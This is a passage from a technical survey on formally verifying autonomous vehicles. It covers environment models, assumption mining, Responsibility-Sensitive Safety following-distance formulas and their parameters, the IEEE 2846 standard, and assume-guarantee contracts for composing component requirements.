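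In *Formally Modeling Autonomous Vehicles in LNT for Simulation and Testing*, Marsso, Mateescu and colleagues (2022) built a **non-deterministic model** of a car driving through a small town of 22 streets and 8 crossroads. The car shares the town with two obstacles, which can stand for pedestrians, cyclists or other cars. An obstacle that makes a random move can turn into any adjoining street or leave, and the model assigns no probabilities to these options. With one random move per obstacle, their software took about a minute on a laptop to enumerate every possible situation, producing 59,781 states and 179,884 transitions between them. A program called a model checker can then examine all of them for violations of a property.

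Such models allow less behavior than they may appear to. In a second, more detailed version of their model, Marsso and colleagues never let obstacles move into an occupied space, so only the car's own moves can cause a collision. To keep the number of states manageable, they also restricted the random moves of distant obstacles to directions that bring them closer to the car. Both restrictions suit their aim of generating interesting tests. In a safety proof, these restrictions would be assumptions, and the first would exclude cases where an obstacle hits the car from behind.

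**Probabilistic models.** If the lead car brakes dangerously with probability $q$ in each minute, and each time leads to a collision, the probability of a collision within an hour is $1-(1-q)^{60}$. For $q = 0.0001$ this is 0.6%. The calculation is exact, but $q$ is usually estimated from limited data, and if the estimate is off by a factor of two, the collision probability is off by about the same factor.

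**Uncertain probabilities.** Seshia and colleagues suggest convex Markov decision processes for this problem. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the system is in one of several states, the controller chooses an action, and the state and action together fix the probability of each possible next state. The convex version replaces each fixed set of probabilities with a range of them. "Convex" means that any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed, which holds for simple intervals and helps to keep the calculation tractable. Let $V_k(s)$ be the worst-case probability of a collision within $k$ steps from state $s$ if the controller acts as well as possible. Then $V_k$ is 1 if the collision has already happened, $V_0$ is 0 otherwise, and for every other state

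$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a}\ \max_{P \in C(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V_k(s')$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the set of distributions that the model allows after action $a$. The maximum takes the worst allowed probabilities at every step, and the minimum takes the best action. In the example there is no choice of action, and the worst value is always 0.0002, so the hourly probability is at most 1.2%. This limit holds even if the true probability drifts during the hour, as long as it remains within the range. A wide range gives a safe but possibly useless answer.

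**Models learned from data.** Learning is a way to obtain a model, so a learned model can also belong to one of the other kinds. Damm and Galbas (2018), in *Exploiting Learning and Scenario-based Specification Languages for the Verification and Validation*, propose fitting a separate probabilistic model to recorded traffic for each class of road user in each type of situation, such as a truck entering a highway. Their models would reproduce traffic violations, including rare "rowdy" driving, as often as they occur in the recordings. An engineer can inspect such a model to see, for instance, how often trucks cut in.

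The generative simulators of 2025 and 2026 are much harder to inspect. GAIA-2, which the British company Wayve presented in March 2025, is a neural network that generates video for several car cameras at once. Engineers can specify the weather, the road layout, the other vehicles and the car's own actions. Waymo followed in February 2026 with the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates laser-scanner data as well as images. Such simulators can test the whole vehicle, including perception, because they supply raw sensor data, which a Scenic program alone does not. They are well suited to finding failures, but nobody can list all the runs that a neural network of this size might generate. If engineers find no failures, that result therefore covers only the runs they sampled. A simulator may also generate realistic rain but show the car ahead stopping in a shorter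 distance than is possible on a wet road.

### Models that allow too much or too little

A model that is too loose keeps proofs valid but raises false alarms, while one that leaves out something real can give false assurance.

Rain gives an example of both. Suppose the grip of the road allows the lead car to brake at up to $a$ m/s², where $a$ can be anywhere from 4 in heavy rain to 8 on a dry road. The follower has older tyres and manages only 80% of $a$. A simple model gives each car its own range, so the lead car may brake at 8 while the follower manages only 3.2. At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, the follower then needs a gap of 99 metres. But this combination requires a dry road under one car and a soaked one under the other. If the model gives both cars the same $a$, the gap falls to

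$$15 + \frac{450}{0.8a} - \frac{450}{a} = 15 + \frac{112.5}{a}$$

which is at most 43 metres. A single added relation removes more than half the distance, and with it many false alarms.

The second model is better but also riskier, because it excludes a case that the first includes. Roads dry unevenly, so a lead car can brake on a dry stretch while the follower is in a puddle. A model can also be too permissive and too restrictive at once. One that links the two cars' grip but lets the lead car reverse at full speed on a motorway would produce false alarms about reversing and false assurance about puddles.

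### Starting from the vehicle

Engineers can begin with the vehicle and work out what must be true of the road for it to meet its requirements, instead of describing the road first and then checking the vehicle. Sanjit Seshia calls this introspective environment modelling and formalised it in a 2019 paper of that name. The aim is to derive the weakest sufficient assumption, $A$, from the system $S$ and the requirement $\Phi$, in a form the vehicle can monitor.

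Seshia and colleagues outlined the procedure in 2017. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" determines some of the sensors the vehicle needs, since it must measure that distance. The vehicle also tracks other features, including traffic lights, the speeds of nearby cars and the likely intentions of their drivers. The search for $A$ covers only these features and the vehicle's internal state. Engineers therefore take the variables from what the vehicle can observe and don't need to start by cataloguing everything on the road.

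The search is easier while engineers are still designing the controller. Software that derives a controller from a requirement sometimes finds that none exists, because some behaviour of the environment would defeat any controller. For the two cars, one such behaviour is sheet ice under the follower. The engineers then add an assumption that rules out this behaviour and try again. Seshia's 2019 paper presents a solution to a simplified version of the problem, for planners whose goals are logical formulas about the order of events. The solution doesn't extend to a complete car with learned perception.

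When the software is too complicated to analyse in this way, engineers can mine assumptions from simulation. They start with a template with a blank, such as "the road allows the follower to brake at $b$ m/s² or more". Suppose the gap is 50 metres and the lead car can brake at 8 m/s². A simulator finds a collision with $b = 4$ but none with $b = 6$, which is a stronger assumption than necessary. Repeatedly trying values in between leads to about 4.9, the weakest assumption of this form that prevents a collision.

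Jin, Donzé, Deshmukh and Seshia used a similar alternation of guessing and searching for counterexamples in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (2015). They filled in the blanks of templates for what a system does, and not for what it needs, but the loop is the same. On a prototype controller for the air supply of a diesel engine, their method uncovered a bug. Torfah and colleagues came closer to mining assumptions in *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (2022). They treat the system as a black box, simulate it, and learn from the results which sequences of observations mean that it is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe. They tested the method on a driving example. (The result is a runtime monitor, a component that checks an assumption during driving.)

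A mined assumption may be wrong because the search missed a collision that the simulator could produce, or because the simulator cannot produce a collision that happens on real roads. For example, if the simulator has no puddles, the value of 4.9 is valid only for roads without them.

### Can anyone list all the variables?

*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) raises an objection to all of these methods. Anything physically possible can happen on a road, so every division of the world into relevant and irrelevant parts is wrong. But an ODD has to be finite, and engineers can't write one without making such a division. Even on a highway, where engineers know the typical conditions well, a cyclist may turn up illegally, and surprises are much more common in a city.

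Standards bodies largely accept that a model of the road environment will be incomplete. ASAM's *Domain model introduction* (2026) states that "no committee can predict all possible actors, actions, and fields" and lets users add their own. ISO says that no practical operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything in the place where a vehicle is meant to operate. It asks developers to define the ODD's boundary objectively and to give the vehicle a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves the ODD. This works for heavy rain, which a car can measure, but it helps less with an unlisted condition, because a car that doesn't represent the condition may not notice that it has left the ODD.

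Damm and Galbas are more optimistic. They argue that because people learn to drive after a moderate amount of training, traffic must have a structure that reduces its variety to a manageable number of classes. A driver changing lanes, for example, considers only whether the gap is big enough, not every possible arrangement of cars. They propose that software learn these classes from databases of recorded traffic and accidents. The software would start with a list of known hazards and look for accidents that the list doesn't explain. For instance, "wet road" doesn't explain why one car left a curve and hit a tree when others got round safely, so the software would refine it to "enough water for aquaplaning". The process would stop when the probability of having missed a factor behind the accidents in the database is below a chosen level.

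The resulting list is complete only for the recordings in the database, so it omits hazards that were never recorded and situations that have so far ended well. Waymo's car overtook a rolling road block without a collision, so a method that learns from accidents and near-accidents might have left out this situation.

A better reply, drawn from introspective modelling, is to make assumptions about effects rather than causes. The assumption "the road allows braking at 5 m/s²" covers ice, wet leaves, gravel, spilled diesel and any slippery substance that nobody has thought of. The engineers need to know only how a cause could affect the vehicle. A cause can lead to a collision with the car ahead in only a few ways, through the follower's brakes, its reaction time, its measurement of the gap, or the motion of the lead car. The objection still holds for requirements about meaning, because no physical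 quantity captures everything a police officer might want a driver to do.

### A world model for AI in general

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia, proposed extending this approach to AI systems of all kinds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires three components: a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world; a safety specification, a definition of the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. These correspond to $E$, $\Phi$ and the verification procedure in the scheme for vehicles.

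Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson argued that strong guarantees about the world would need models of things like human biology that are far more detailed than any that exist, and measurements of the starting conditions that nobody could collect. Defenders can answer that a world model can be loose or probabilistic, like the models above, and still support a proof.

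Experience with vehicles supports both sides. Loose models work when harm can come only through a few measurable quantities, such as the gap between two cars. But driving is a narrow task that engineers have studied for decades, and they still can't define a rolling road block for every case. An AI system that gives medical advice or writes software affects the world in many more ways. Better automated provers would not remove this difficulty, because the difficulty is in making the model match the world.

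### Testing the model against the road

Bozga and Sifakis (2021), in *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, criticise industrial simulators for running on game engines, which are designed more for realistic images than for precise semantics. A simulator may not even check that the pieces of its road map fit together geometrically. They argue that billions of simulated miles without an accident prove little unless someone can explain how simulated miles relate to real ones.

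One partial check compares two models. Goyal and colleagues wrote a simplified model of highway traffic and gave a model checker the claim that a particular scenario, such as two cars changing lanes in turn, could never occur. The checker's counterexample is a run in which the scenario does occur, and their software, VIVAS, turns this run into a detailed simulation. VIVAS then checks whether the vehicle met its requirement and whether the simulation followed the intended scenario. If the simulation did not follow the scenario, the simplified model may be too imprecise. This check can't reveal errors in the simulator, because VIVAS treats the simulator as correct.

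Engineers need data from real roads to test a model of the environment, and the appropriate test depends on the kind of model. A single recording of a lead car braking at 8.5 m/s² refutes a non-deterministic model that limits braking to 8 m/s², but no number of recordings of gentler braking can confirm it. A probabilistic model has to match the recorded frequencies. If it predicts dangerous braking once in 1,000 minutes, then 100,000 recorded minutes should contain about 100 cases, and 300 would show that the model is wrong. 100,000 minutes would be too few to test a prediction of once in ten million minutes.

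Recordings are also limited in closed-loop testing, where the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. If the simulated follower brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the car behind it would react differently, and the recording doesn't show how. So engineers also repeat simulated scenarios with a real car on a test track. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont and colleagues did this with an autonomous car and a dummy pedestrian crossing its path. More than nine in ten of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only about three in five of the unsafe ones were also unsafe there. Most of the simulator's errors were therefore false alarms. The few cases that were safe in simulation but unsafe on the track matter more, because engineers who relied on the simulator alone would have had no reason to test them there.

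## What may a vehicle assume about other road users?

Most of the gaps calculated so far depend on a limit for how hard the lead car can brake. No practical limit follows from physics alone, since a car that hits a fallen boulder stops almost at once, so someone has to decide what the follower may reasonably assume.

The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a driver-assistance company owned by Intel. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Drivers who prepared for the worst that everyone else could do would never get anywhere, so drivers prepare for a reasonable worst case. RSS puts numbers on this worst case and derives five driving rules from it: don't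 hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

### The minimum following distance

The first rule leads to the stopping-distance calculation from the first section, except that in the worst case the follower now accelerates at $a_{\text{follower}}$ throughout its reaction time $\tau$. As before, $b_{\text{lead}}$ is the hardest braking the model allows for the lead car, and $b_{\text{follower}}$ is the least braking the follower is guaranteed to apply.

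Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with $\tau$ = 0.5 s, $a_{\text{follower}}$ = 3 m/s², $b_{\text{follower}}$ = 4 m/s² and $b_{\text{lead}}$ = 8 m/s². While reacting, the follower covers 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. It needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The lead car stops in 25 metres, so the gap at the start must be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. In general,

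$$d_{\min} = v_{\text{follower}}\,\tau + \frac{a_{\text{follower}}\,\tau^2}{2} + \frac{(v_{\text{follower}} + a_{\text{follower}}\,\tau)^2}{2b_{\text{follower}}} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}$$

or zero if this comes out negative. Here is the same calculation with other assumptions about braking:

| Hardest braking by the lead car | Least braking by the follower | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
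|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 43 m |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 48 m |
| 12 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 51 m |
| stops dead | 4 m/s² | 68 m |
| 8 m/s² | 3 m/s², as on a wetter road | 62 m |

The requirement, never to hit the car ahead, is the same in every row. Only the environment model changes.

The formula compares the two cars' stopping positions, which is enough if the follower brakes more weakly than the lead car, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that it can fail if the follower has the better brakes. If the lead car brakes at 4 m/s² and the follower at 8 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, since the follower needs much less room to stop. But the lead car slows while the follower is reacting, and the gap shrinks by 2.4 metres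 before the two speeds are equal again. If the cars start one metre apart, they collide while both are moving. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for such cases. The original proof assumes that the follower brakes more weakly, so it is still valid, but an engineer who overlooks this assumption will get a wrong answer.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that RSS is safe and optimal for cars travelling one behind the other. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

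### Why nobody crashes if everybody complies

Cars can't always keep the minimum gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap becomes too small, and RSS defines a "proper response" to it. During the reaction time $\tau$, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than $a_{\text{follower}}$. After that it must brake at $b_{\text{follower}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops and the gap is still too small, it must stay where it is.

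The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, there is no collision, because the cars have to come too close before they can touch. If the gap becomes dangerous, it equals the minimum distance at that instant, which by definition gives the follower enough room to stop. The follower responds properly, and either the gap becomes safe again while the follower is braking, or the follower stops and waits until the gap is safe. Either way, the cars reach another safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies from there.

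Under RSS, a car with several neighbours works out the proper response to each separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. This works only if the required responses never conflict. RSS therefore gives the duty of keeping a distance to the follower alone. If a lead car also had to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

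On a road with several lanes, RSS adds a minimum sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which of the two distances became too short last. For example, suppose a car in the next lane is 15 metres ahead of the follower and starts to move into the follower's lane. The two cars were already too close lengthwise, so the car changing lanes must stop moving sideways.

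Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars collide if every road user keeps within the assumed limits and responds properly, a result they call "utopia". More usefully for a single vehicle, they also prove that on a single-lane road, a car that responds properly won't hit the car ahead, however badly everyone else drives, as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than $b_{\text{lead}}$ and doesn't move backwards. Hasuo (2022) writes in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that such rules are valuable because they reduce the broad goal of safety to conditions that someone can check. Later work extends the rules from single distances to whole manoeuvres.

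*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers in recorded German traffic were closer than a safe distance about 8% of the time, assuming a reaction time of one second. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. A careful car can't fully protect itself against such drivers, because on a wide highway it will sometimes have cars on every side and nowhere to go if one swerves. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this risk, since a car could avoid such positions only by staying parked.

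Collisions can also happen when nobody drives badly. Koopman and colleagues list events that would violate the formula's assumptions. A boulder can fall in front of the lead car, the follower's brakes can overheat, or a truck can spill its load across the road, as one carrying slime eels did. The lead car can also swerve out of the lane and reveal a much slower car close ahead.

### A standard without numbers

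In 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published IEEE 2846-2022, a standard on such assumptions. It isn't tied to RSS, and IEEE (2022) describes it as a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider when they build safety-related models for automated driving.

The working group's slides, which IEEE (2022) released shortly before the standard, show that the standard lists the properties of other road users' motion that a developer has to bound in each of several common driving situations. When a car follows another, the developer must bound the lead car's braking. If there is also a car behind, the developer must bound that car's acceleration, minimum braking and reaction time too. The standard gives these bounds as symbols, without values. They should cover behaviour that is reasonably foreseeable, which the working group defines as "technically possible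 and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but it doesn't specify a rate. One developer could therefore assume that lead cars brake at up to 6 m/s² and another that they brake at up to 10 m/s², if each can defend the figure. In the example above, their cars would keep gaps of 35 and 48 metres respectively.

Regulators had set very few such values by then, and the working group knew of only two. The slides mention a German rule that lets an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². They also cite the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which classes any braking above 5 m/s² by the automated car itself as an emergency manoeuvre.

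IEEE has since extended the standard with an amendment, 2846a-2025, which adds lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reported that the approved draft was on sale in May 2026 and that the formal version would follow in the summer. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025, describes how developers can choose values, update them as a situation unfolds, and validate them.

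According to IEEE's working group page, the standard doesn't cover errors of perception and prediction, and following it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. This excludes much of what went wrong in the recalls by Waymo, one of the working group's eight voting members. A standard that bounds how hard others brake and accelerate wouldn't have covered the cars' mistaken predictions about school buses, or police officers' hand signals.

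### How cautious is too cautious?

The most common criticism of RSS is that cars must keep impractically large gaps to allow for the worst case. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum gap at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second, for many combinations of the two cars' braking. The gaps ranged from 1.4 metres, for a follower that brakes far better than the car ahead, to 727 metres, for a follower on ice behind a car that can stop instantly. They doubt other road users would tolerate a kilometre gap on a warm summer day.

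The required following distance can be large even on dry roads. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which explains the suggested values in its open-source RSS software, gives an example for city traffic at 50 km/h. With a reaction time of two seconds, the follower needs 40 metres if it doesn't accelerate while reacting, and about 80 metres if it might accelerate at 4 m/s². German drivers customarily leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 25 metres here.

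An obvious remedy is to use the follower's actual acceleration instead of the worst case. In the example at 20 m/s, a follower that isn't accelerating would need 35 metres instead of 43. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested a change of this type in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*. They replaced the maximum acceleration in the formula with the follower's acceleration one time step earlier, treating negative values as zero, and added a gap for cars at a standstill. They then built the original and modified distances into two automatic controllers and evaluated them on 6,146 recorded cases of drivers in Shanghai following another car on a freeway, including 223 near-crashes.

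With the modified formula, the controllers drove faster on average and kept smaller gaps. RSS also reduced the severity of at least 80% of the human drivers' near-crashes. With one of the controllers, the modified formula raised the average minimum time to collision (the time until the cars would touch at their current speeds) from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds in most of the near-crashes. The results suggest that the original formula requires somewhat larger gaps than necessary in ordinary traffic. But 223 near-crashes are too few to include many of the rare events for which engineers choose worst-case values, such as a lead car that stops dead.

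Intel considered a similar change and decided against it. A car can speed up unintentionally, for instance on a downhill slope, and the software would have to account for every such case. If regulators adopted the formula, a car would also have to keep the full distance regardless of its planned motion.

Koopman and colleagues would keep the worst case but make it local. They propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, which they call micro-ODDs, such as flat dry pavement or steep roads with ice. Engineers then prove a following distance for each part from the worst values in that part alone, and the car switches between distances as conditions change. The uncertainty is now about which part the car is in. For example, near freezing, the car should switch to an icy micro-ODD before it reaches a bridge, even if it has detected no ice. It might also have to test its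 brakes from time to time to find out how well they work. This makes normal driving practical, but the guarantee fails if the car picks the wrong part. (The work was a joint project with Intel, which funded it and employed one of the three researchers.)

### Who chooses the values?

Supporters and critics of RSS largely agree that its formula can't determine what is reasonable. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which favours RSS, treats this as a strength because developers can tune the parameters to local expectations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because a lower assumed maximum for the lead car's braking improves traffic flow but is exceeded more often.

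Choosing a limit involves judging how often road users will exceed it. Whoever writes "Lead cars brake at no more than 8 m/s²" as an assumption for a functional requirement has, in practice, decided that harder braking is rare enough to ignore. Koopman and colleagues warn that presenting as a worst case a bound that is only probably true "simply buries the problem". A regulator could make that judgement explicit by publishing, along with the limit, an estimate of how often lead cars exceed it.

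Such values can be taken from recorded traffic, but everyday driving includes very little emergency braking. Huang, Elli and colleagues, in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, proposed a method for calibrating RSS on recordings of everyday driving. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) used highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, to set values for several other measures of safety. It arrived at a maximum deceleration of 4.4 m/s² for cars and 3.2 m/s² for trucks. If an engineer used 4.4 m/s² as the limit for the lead car in the example at 20 m/s, the minimum gap would fall from 43 to 23 metres. A lead car that braked at 8 m/s², which Intel gives as a German driving-school rule of thumb for hard braking, could then cause a collision. Intel adds that modern cars can reach 12 m/s².

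*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose its values to match the German custom of leaving a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, rather than fitting them to recordings. It assumes that the follower accelerates at 5 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.6 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more, while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². This gives a gap of 48 metres at 100 km/h, close to the customary 50. Drivers already accept this gap, but it is safe only if the follower can brake at 6 m/s², which it may not manage in rain.

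*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how other vehicles will move, estimates limits on their braking and acceleration from recorded vehicle paths, so the limits vary with the road, the weather and driving styles. This reduces excessive caution and may well improve predictions. However, the limits would be a weak basis for a proof, because a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard.

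Large margins are also unhelpful in testing. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test scenarios, treats the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and adds a second, shorter distance for cars that react instantly and brake as hard as physically possible. For two cars at 20 m/s with equally good brakes, that distance is zero. Situations between the two distances are useful tests because they are dangerous under RSS, but an ideal driver could still avoid a crash.

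*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run part of their driving software on remote computers. Any delay in the connection would count as reaction time in the formula. An extra 0.2 seconds would raise the minimum gap in the example from 43 to 51 metres.

### Cars and people the vehicle can't see

The formula takes the gap and the two speeds as given, so it offers no guarantee if perception misses the car ahead, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out. To address this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separately propose independent sensing systems that check one another and a bound on how often they fail together.

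RSS's fourth rule covers hidden objects, but it needs further assumptions. If a car had to expect a vehicle at the worst possible speed behind every building, it could hardly enter a junction, so it has to assume a reasonable limit on the speed of hidden traffic. Someone has to choose that limit too. Similarly, Koopman and colleagues point out that traffic would come to a halt if drivers assumed that a child was about to run out from behind every parked car. People judge the risk from context, for instance slowing down when a ball rolls into the street, and micro-ODDs could include such cues. But a safety proof for the cautious micro-ODD would cover the child only if the car had switched to that micro-ODD in time.

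### Blame and safety

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, which is a weaker goal than never being in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a crossing on red while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement and drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, the car must brake. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits them, the car isn't responsible.

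This distinction is useful for investigating crashes. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a way of searching for failures in simulation and calls it unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow the rules all the time. It uses RSS to assign responsibility for a crash to any party that did not respond properly once the situation became dangerous. Engineers can then focus on crashes their own software could have prevented.

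But the pedestrian is injured whoever is to blame. Human drivers often slow down when someone at the kerb looks distracted, and RSS doesn't require a car to do so. Defenders of RSS can point to its fifth rule, which requires a car to compensate for other people's mistakes when it can. If another car has failed to respond properly and a collision is coming, the car must brake or swerve to avoid the collision, provided it can do so without violating its duties to anyone else. It plans this manoeuvre assuming that the other car will keep accelerating or braking as it is now.

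The fifth rule narrows the gap between avoiding blame and avoiding crashes, but it applies only once the situation is dangerous, and only if a way out exists. Two cars could obey all five rules and still have very different crash rates if one slows down early near distracted pedestrians and the other relies on its right of way. A proof that both cars comply with RSS doesn't show which one hurts fewer people. To find that out, engineers need to know how often other road users make mistakes around each car and how those encounters end.

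## How are functional requirements combined so that a vehicle is safe by construction?

RSS models the following car as a single unit that reacts in time and brakes hard enough. But different teams and suppliers build the sensors, the software and the brakes, and no single part can keep the car from hitting the one ahead. Engineers therefore divide the requirement on the car into requirements on its parts, and prove that the parts together meet the original requirement. They call this approach constructive, and the result safe by construction, because they derive the car's behaviour from its requirements instead of only checking a finished design.

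### Contracts

A contract is a pair $(A, G)$ of an assumption and a guarantee attached to a component. *Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Compositional Testing*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, gives the usual definitions in terms of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of the quantities involved, such as the gap, the speeds and the brake command. $A$ is the set of behaviours in which the assumption holds, $G$ is the set in which the guarantee holds, and $M$ is the set that the component can produce. The component meets the contract if

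$$M \subseteq G \cup \neg A$$

where $\neg A$ contains every behaviour outside $A$. In words, each behaviour of the component either satisfies the guarantee or breaks the assumption. Brakes with the contract "if the road has grip, the car slows at 6 m/s² or more" still meet it when the car slides on ice. Engineers often write the "if" into the guarantee itself, replacing $G$ with $G \cup \neg A$, and then call the contract saturated.

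A contract $C_1$ refines another contract $C_2$ if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much:

$$A_2 \subseteq A_1 \quad\text{and}\quad G_1 \cup \neg A_1 \subseteq G_2 \cup \neg A_2$$

Any component that meets $C_1$ can then replace one that meets $C_2$, and the rest of the proof remains valid. Suppose a car has a distance sensor that is accurate to within 1 metre in rain of up to 7.6 mm per hour. A new sensor that is accurate to within half a metre in rain of up to 50 mm per hour refines the old contract. A sensor that is accurate to within 10 centimetres, but only in dry weather, does not refine it. The same check applies to software updates. Waymo's August 2025 release changed the predictions that another part of its software relied on, and the school bus incidents followed.

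### The following car in three parts

The simplest controller brakes at a set gap, whatever the car ahead is doing. Suppose the follower never exceeds 30 metres per second, and its brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² within half a second of when it should react. As in the first section, it needs at most 90 metres to stop, including 15 before the brakes take effect. If it reacts when the true gap is 91 metres, it stops with a metre to spare, even behind a stationary car. The distance estimate may be a metre too high, so the controller has to brake when the estimated gap is 92 metres.

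| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate | Rain is at most 7.6 mm per hour | The estimate is within 1 metre of the true gap |
| Controller | The estimate is within 1 metre of the true gap | Speed stays at or below 30 m/s, and full braking is demanded within 0.1 seconds whenever the true gap is 91 metres or less |
| Brakes | The road allows braking at 6 m/s² | The car slows at 6 m/s² or more within 0.4 seconds of a demand, until it stops or the demand ends |

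The guarantee in the first row discharges the controller's assumption, meaning that it makes the assumption true so the environment doesn't have to. The environment must still satisfy the assumptions about rain and grip, because no component can discharge them. Three more assumptions appear only when the engineers do the arithmetic to derive "never hit the car ahead" from the three guarantees: the gap must be more than 91 metres at the start, the car ahead must not reverse, and nobody may cut in closer than 91 metres. Assumptions like these are easy to lose because they aren't in any component's contract, so no team is responsible for them.

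Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, use two conditions to check such a division. They apply them to an aircraft that steers itself from the gate to the runway. If the whole system has the contract $(A, G)$, the parts have the contracts $(A_i, G_i)$, and all the guarantees are in saturated form, then the division is correct if

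$$\bigcap_i G_i \subseteq G \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \cap \bigcap_{j \neq i} G_j \subseteq A_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

The first condition requires the parts' guarantees to together imply the guarantee of the whole. The second requires the environment and the other parts to satisfy each part's assumption.

Engineers can also compose two contracts without knowing the contract of the whole. For saturated contracts, the result is

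$$C_1 \parallel C_2 = \big((A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2),\ \ G_1 \cap G_2\big)$$

The combined guarantee is that both original guarantees hold. The combined assumption is weaker than the two original assumptions together, because it leaves out whatever the components provide for each other. For the distance estimate and the controller, the combined assumption is the limit on rain, apart from behaviours that the two components never produce.

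A related operation, the quotient, uses the contracts of the whole and the existing parts to calculate what a missing part must do. Suppose the engineers have the estimate and the controller but no brakes yet. After the half-second delay, the car has 76 metres left to stop from 30 metres per second, so they can tell a supplier that the brakes must decelerate the car at about 5.9 m/s².

A gap of 92 metres is impractical on a busy highway. A controller that also measures the lead car's speed could follow at about 36 metres, but only on the assumption that the lead car brakes no harder than 8 m/s². Because of this extra assumption, the new controller doesn't refine the simple controller's contract. The engineers have to add the braking limit to the whole car's assumptions and check the division again.

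### Circular arguments

When components rely on one another, an argument about them can be circular. Suppose a following car has a camera and a radar and, to suppress false alarms, each reports a car ahead only if the other does too. The camera's contract is "if the radar reports the car, so does the camera", and the radar's contract is the reverse. Two sensors that never report anything meet both contracts, and the following car then drives into the car ahead. So using each sensor's guarantee to satisfy the other's assumption does not prove that both report the car.

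The engineer's mistake was to use the bare guarantee, "the radar reports the car", before establishing its assumption. The radar's saturated guarantee is only that the radar reports the car if the camera does. This does not imply that the radar reports the car, so the second of the two conditions above fails.

Two components' guarantees can safely depend on each other if everything holds at the start and each guarantee depends only on what the other components did up to an earlier moment. Suppose the brakes deliver 6 m/s² as long as full braking never lasts more than ten seconds, after which they overheat. If the brakes deliver 6 m/s², the car stops within about five seconds, so the controller can guarantee that full braking never lasts more than ten seconds. Each guarantee depends on the other, but the engineers can put the steps in order of time. The brakes are cool at the start and work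 for the first ten seconds whatever the controller does, and the car stops within that time.

This method works for guarantees that nothing bad happens, but it can fail for guarantees that something good eventually happens. For example, if two cars at a junction each move off only after the other has gone, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

### Computing a controller from its requirements

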